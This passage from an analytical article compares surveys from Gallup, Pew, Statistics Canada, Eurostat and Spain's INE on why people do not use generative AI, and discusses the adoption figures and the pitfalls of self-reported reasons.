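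Those two answers amount to the same thing for the welder, but they are more worrying from an accountant. Statistics Canada also found that 46% of workers did not use AI in occupations where it could help a lot with their existing work, such as medicine, teaching and engineering. HR Reporter adds that 57% of those aged 25 to 54 in this group used it, compared with 39% of those under 25. The youngest workers may use it less because their tasks are more junior, and are unlikely to be held back by unfamiliarity with the tools.

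### In Europe, privacy is rarely the main reason

The largest official survey comes from the European Union. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports the main reason that the others gave:

- 64% felt no need to use it.
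- 14% were not sure how to use it.
- 9% did not know the tools existed.
- 7% had privacy or security concerns.

*Individuals* (2026), a data page from the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), shows that the only answer in Eurostat's data besides the four with published shares is "other". A European with an ethical objection had to choose "other" or an answer that did not really fit. The four published shares leave about 6% for "other".

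Spain's statistics institute, INE, reports that 67.1% of the 21.7 million people in Spain who had not used generative AI in the previous three months said it was not necessary. But 43.8% had concerns about privacy, security or protection, and 43.4% did not know how to use the tools. People could evidently give several reasons, since the shares for all the reasons add up to 207%.

"No need" is about as common in Spain (67%) as in the EU (64%), but privacy is cited six times as often in Spain. Spaniards surely don't worry six times as much about privacy as other Europeans, though they may worry somewhat more. Most people with a privacy concern probably don't consider it their main reason.

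Gallup's two surveys of non-users show the same pattern. When people gave a single main reason, far more cited doubt that AI could help than feeling unsafe, but when they could give several, privacy and security concerns were about as common as that doubt. Although the groups and wording differed, two pairs of surveys on different continents suggest that a lack of need is often the main reason, while privacy is more often an additional one.

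| Survey | Non-users of what | Reasons per person | Most common reason | Privacy or security | Ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, February 2026 | AI at work, where the employer has it | Several | Prefer current way of working, 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Chatbots, all US adults | Several, each rated | Not interested, 60% (major) | 54% (major) | Not offered |
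| Statistics Canada, from HR Reporter | Generative AI at work | Probably few | Does not apply to job, 56% | 9.8%, with ethics and environment | Part of the 9.8% |
| Eurostat | Generative AI, ages 16 to 74 | One | No need, 64% | 7% | Not offered |
| INE | Generative AI, Spain | Several | Not necessary, 67% | 44% | Not offered |

The most common reason in every row is some version of not needing or wanting AI, but these answers are not interchangeable. For example, a person can be curious about AI and still have no need for it. Gallup's version is the mildest, because nearly anyone who does not use AI could say they prefer how they work now. It is therefore a little surprising that Gallup's share is the lowest of the five. Gallup's non-users all work for employers that have AI, so fewer of them are in jobs where it has no use.

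### Software engineers give different reasons

AI has so many uses in programming that few programmers can say it does not apply to their work. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. One in five, or about 40 people, did not use generative AI. Their main reasons were a lack of skills or time, followed by seeing no need for the tools and finding them immature.

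The order of the reasons is uncertain because the sample had only 40 people and was not random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points on each percentage. The complaint about immature tools is also at least a year old, and coding tools have improved a lot since.

By contrast, the scientists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed cited ethics and protecting their own skills each more than twice as often as unfamiliarity with the tools. Both groups write code, so the kind of work cannot explain the difference. University scientists may have more freedom to refuse a tool on principle, and engineers with deadlines may have no time to learn one. The scientists also answered in their own words, so they could give reasons that a researcher might not have thought to list.

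### Did more access bring more users?

What workers do is another check on the reasons they give. If lack of access keeps many workers from using AI, more of them should use it once their employers adopt it. The 2025 figures below come from Gallup, the figures for the second quarter of 2026 from Kemp, and the August figures from Gallup's tracking page. The shares of infrequent users and non-users were calculated by subtraction.

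| Share of US employees | Q2 2025 | February 2026 | Q2 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say their organization has AI | – | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| Frequent users | 19% | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Infrequent users | 21% | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| Non-users | 60% | 50% | 48% | 47% |

The first cell is empty because Gallup had not yet added "don't know" to the question about employers.

Between February and August 2026, the share of employees who said their organization had AI rose by eight points, while the share who used AI rose by three, from 50% to 53%. The smaller rise in use does not show that lack of access was a minor barrier, because some employees at organizations that newly adopted AI were already using it, and others will not use it whatever their employer does.

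A rough calculation shows how large a rise to expect:

1. In February, users probably made up 65% to 80% of employees in AI-adopting organizations.
2. For users to be 50% of all employees, they must have made up 29% to 40% of everyone else. For example, (50 − 0.41 × 65) ÷ 0.59 = 40.
3. The gap between the two groups was therefore 25 to 51 points.
4. If an employer's adoption of AI closed the whole gap, moving 8% of the workforce from one group to the other would raise total use by 2 to 4 points.

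The actual rise of three points is in the middle of that range, so it is about what we would expect if access explained the entire difference between the two groups. But we would see the same rise if access had no effect and the new users started because the tools got better or a colleague showed them how.

In the quarter before February, the share of employees who said their organization had adopted AI rose by three points, and the share using AI rose by four. By the same calculation, access could explain only about one point of the rise in use, so most of it must have had other causes.

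By the estimate above, about a third of employees who do not report having AI at their organization use it anyway, perhaps often through personal accounts. A separate survey, the GenAI Adoption Tracker, measures the share of employed US adults who use generative AI for their jobs, whether or not their employer has adopted it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that this share rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026.

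The employer figures also have a weakness, because their second-quarter rise may partly reflect greater awareness of AI that employers already had. Kemp argues that the rise reflects real adoption, since the share of employees who did not know whether their organization had AI stayed at one in five. But that share would also stay the same if equal numbers moved from "no" to "don't know" and from "don't know" to "yes". And an employer that adopted AI in July may not have given most of its staff a tool by August.

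Comparing the same employees before and after their employers adopted AI would provide much better evidence, especially if the comparison included employees whose employers did not adopt AI during the same months.

### Do non-users become users?

Makridis tracks the same people over time and finds that growth in AI use after 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent users, not from new users. By mid-2025, about a third of occasional users were becoming frequent users from one survey to the next. This fits the idea that non-users have settled reasons for not using AI.

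But Gallup's totals show that many people did start. From the second quarter of 2025 to August 2026, the share of non-users fell from 60% to 47%. The share of frequent users rose by the same 13 points, while the share of infrequent users was the same at both dates. Most likely, infrequent users became frequent ones and former non-users took their place. Makridis's finding therefore describes the growth in frequent use better than the growth in the number of users.

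Some of the fall in non-use may come from workforce turnover rather than from workers changing their minds. When a 66-year-old who never used AI retires and a 22-year-old who uses it every day is hired, the share of non-users falls. But over little more than a year, turnover could account for only a small part of the 13-point fall.

Pew asked non-users how likely they were to use chatbots in the next 12 months. Most (67%) thought it unlikely, including 40% who said "not at all" likely. Another 16% thought it somewhat likely, 5% thought it very or extremely likely, and 12% were not sure.

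In Pew's survey, 21% of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to start using chatbots. If they all did and no current user stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60% in a year. Among employees, the share of non-users fell from 60% to 47% in about 15 months, a drop equal to 22% of the original non-users. Use can therefore keep growing quickly even if most non-users are right that they will not start soon.

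Workers may still be worse at predicting their own use than adults in general, because an employer can decide for them. A worker who doesn't plan to use a chatbot will probably start if their employer replaces the help desk with one.

Workers who start using AI may also not use it much or keep using it. Some infrequent users in Makridis's study had stopped by the next survey they answered. Roach reports that 24.9% of workers in Canada who used generative AI used it for almost none of their tasks. Many of these people are closer to non-users than to colleagues who use AI all day, and forgetting a few prompts could be enough to make them count as non-users.

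None of these figures links a person's reason to whether that person later used AI. Gallup could check how many of the people who gave each reason in February were using AI a year later. If people with ethical objections had started as often as people who preferred their current methods, the ethical objection would look less like a barrier. The moralization researchers found that a moral attitude predicted lower use months later, but they measured that attitude differently from Gallup and tested it on a single task.

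### Why people's own reasons can mislead

People can pick a reason from a list that they would not have thought of themselves. Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes an experiment that asked Americans what children most need to learn to prepare for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only about 5% gave that answer when they had to answer in their own words.

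The 62% may have been sincere, recognizing a view they held but would not have put into words. Some of Gallup's non-users could likewise have agreed that they were ethically opposed to AI without having thought of it as their reason before. People also rarely volunteer a reason that is missing from the list, so Pew could not have found ethical opposition and Gallup could not have found much about accuracy.

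Some respondents also put little effort into choosing. In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, Krosnick (1991) argued that people who find a question tiring settle for an answer that seems good enough. They may take the first acceptable option or agree with whatever the researcher suggests. Showing the reasons in random order spreads the advantage of appearing early evenly across the list, but it does not stop people from agreeing with the reasons they are shown.

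People can also be wrong about why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

An office worker who has never got around to trying AI is in a similar position. They have no decision to remember, so "I prefer to work the way I do now" is an easy answer, but it may only describe their habit without explaining it. The real cause could be that nobody else on the team uses AI. Employees with a supportive manager are far more likely to use AI frequently, yet no reason in Gallup's published results concerns managers or colleagues. A worker who has only had one kind of manager is unlikely to notice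 the manager's influence.

Some self-reports are more reliable. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to at the time, and that errors arise mostly when they have to infer a cause afterward. By that standard, the quarter of Gallup's non-users who tried AI and found it unhelpful gave a more reliable reason than the 46% who prefer their current methods, because they were reporting a particular experience. The first group could still be wrong about whether a newer tool would help.

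Finally, people tend to give answers that make them look good. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviews evidence that people underreport embarrassing behavior such as drug use, and that they admit more when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks. Gallup's respondents answered on the web, which should reduce this tendency.

Which answers seem respectable also depends on where someone works. An illustrator whose friends despise AI may exaggerate an ethical objection, while a programmer at an AI company may hide one. Some people who say they never use AI probably do, since HR Reporter cites a study in which 43% of workers felt guilty about using it to produce work. Pew's 3% figure for fear of other people's judgment may also be too low, because that fear is a little embarrassing to admit.

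Fear of being replaced is probably the reason in Gallup's survey that people would most like to hide. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how common such a reason is. They would show half of the non-users four ordinary reasons and the other half the same four plus fear of being replaced, then ask everyone only how many apply. If the averages were 1.7 and 1.9, about 20% of non-users would have that fear, though nobody would have had to admit to it. With 1,200 people in each half, the estimate would have a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points, so the method could detect the fear only if it were widespread.
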